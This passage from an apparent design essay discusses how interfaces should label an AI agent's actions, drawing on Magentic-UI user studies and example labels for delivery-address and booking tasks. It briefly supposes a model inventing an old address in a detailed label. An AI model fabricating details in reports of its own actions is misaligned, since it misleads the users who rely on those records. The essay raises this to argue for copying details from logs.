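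The label for run D covers everything up to the second save, so the software can't write it until 10:03:13. Until then, a live display would have to show the same label as for run A and then replace it. The new label also doesn't state a purpose, because the purpose can't be determined from the log. If the software has an instruction such as "Find out what delivery to Mill Lane costs", the label can be much shorter: "Checked delivery to Mill Lane: 14.90; old address restored".

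### Objections

The new labels are longer, and people already find these displays tiring. The label for run B has 48 characters, twice as many as "Updated delivery address". In the first Magentic-UI study, nine of the 12 participants complained that the interface's text, screenshots and plans were wordy, repetitive or hard to make sense of. But some failures can be described briefly. "Address rejected: no postcode" has 29 characters and would fit even Crush's limit of about 30. The interface can also keep labels short for ordinary successes and use longer ones for steps that departed from the usual course, which would make those steps easier to spot in a list.

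Readers may learn to skip hedges such as "outcome not seen" and "inferred". If "outcome not seen" appears beside 40 of 55 steps, most people will stop reading it after the first few and miss it beside the one payment that matters. Taking more screenshots makes hedges rarer, and so does leaving them off steps that can do no harm. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study suggested highlighting the requirements that the agent hadn't verified, and an interface could do the same for unconfirmed payments and deletions.

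A more serious worry is that a wrong label is more convincing when it is detailed. If a model invents the old address, "Changed delivery address from 5 Hill Road to 12 Mill Lane" will mislead more people than a vague "Updated delivery address" would. Ticks can also create false confidence, as the third Magentic-UI study suggests. One participant remarked that with a check mark the system seemed "100% confident". The software should therefore copy details such as addresses directly from the log, and show a tick only if the outcome field contains evidence of success. If the software can read the application's stored data, comparing that data before and after the step gives better evidence than any screenshot.

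Finally, purpose labels are quick to read. Someone looking through a week of activity wants to find "Book train to Edinburgh", not eleven entries about stations, dates and seats. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies also wanted an overview from which they could open the details. This is a good argument for using purposes as headings, at least when they come from the user's own instruction. The heading just has to read as a goal, with the outcome beside it:

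```
Change delivery address      not saved: postcode missing
Book train to Edinburgh      booked, 9:40 on Friday
Delete emails from X         none found
```

A reader can scan the left column as quickly as any list of purposes. Only the right column would have been different if the run had gone differently. When there is no instruction to copy, as in most histories of a person's own activity, the heading can name what the person worked on, such as "Delivery address", without guessing why.
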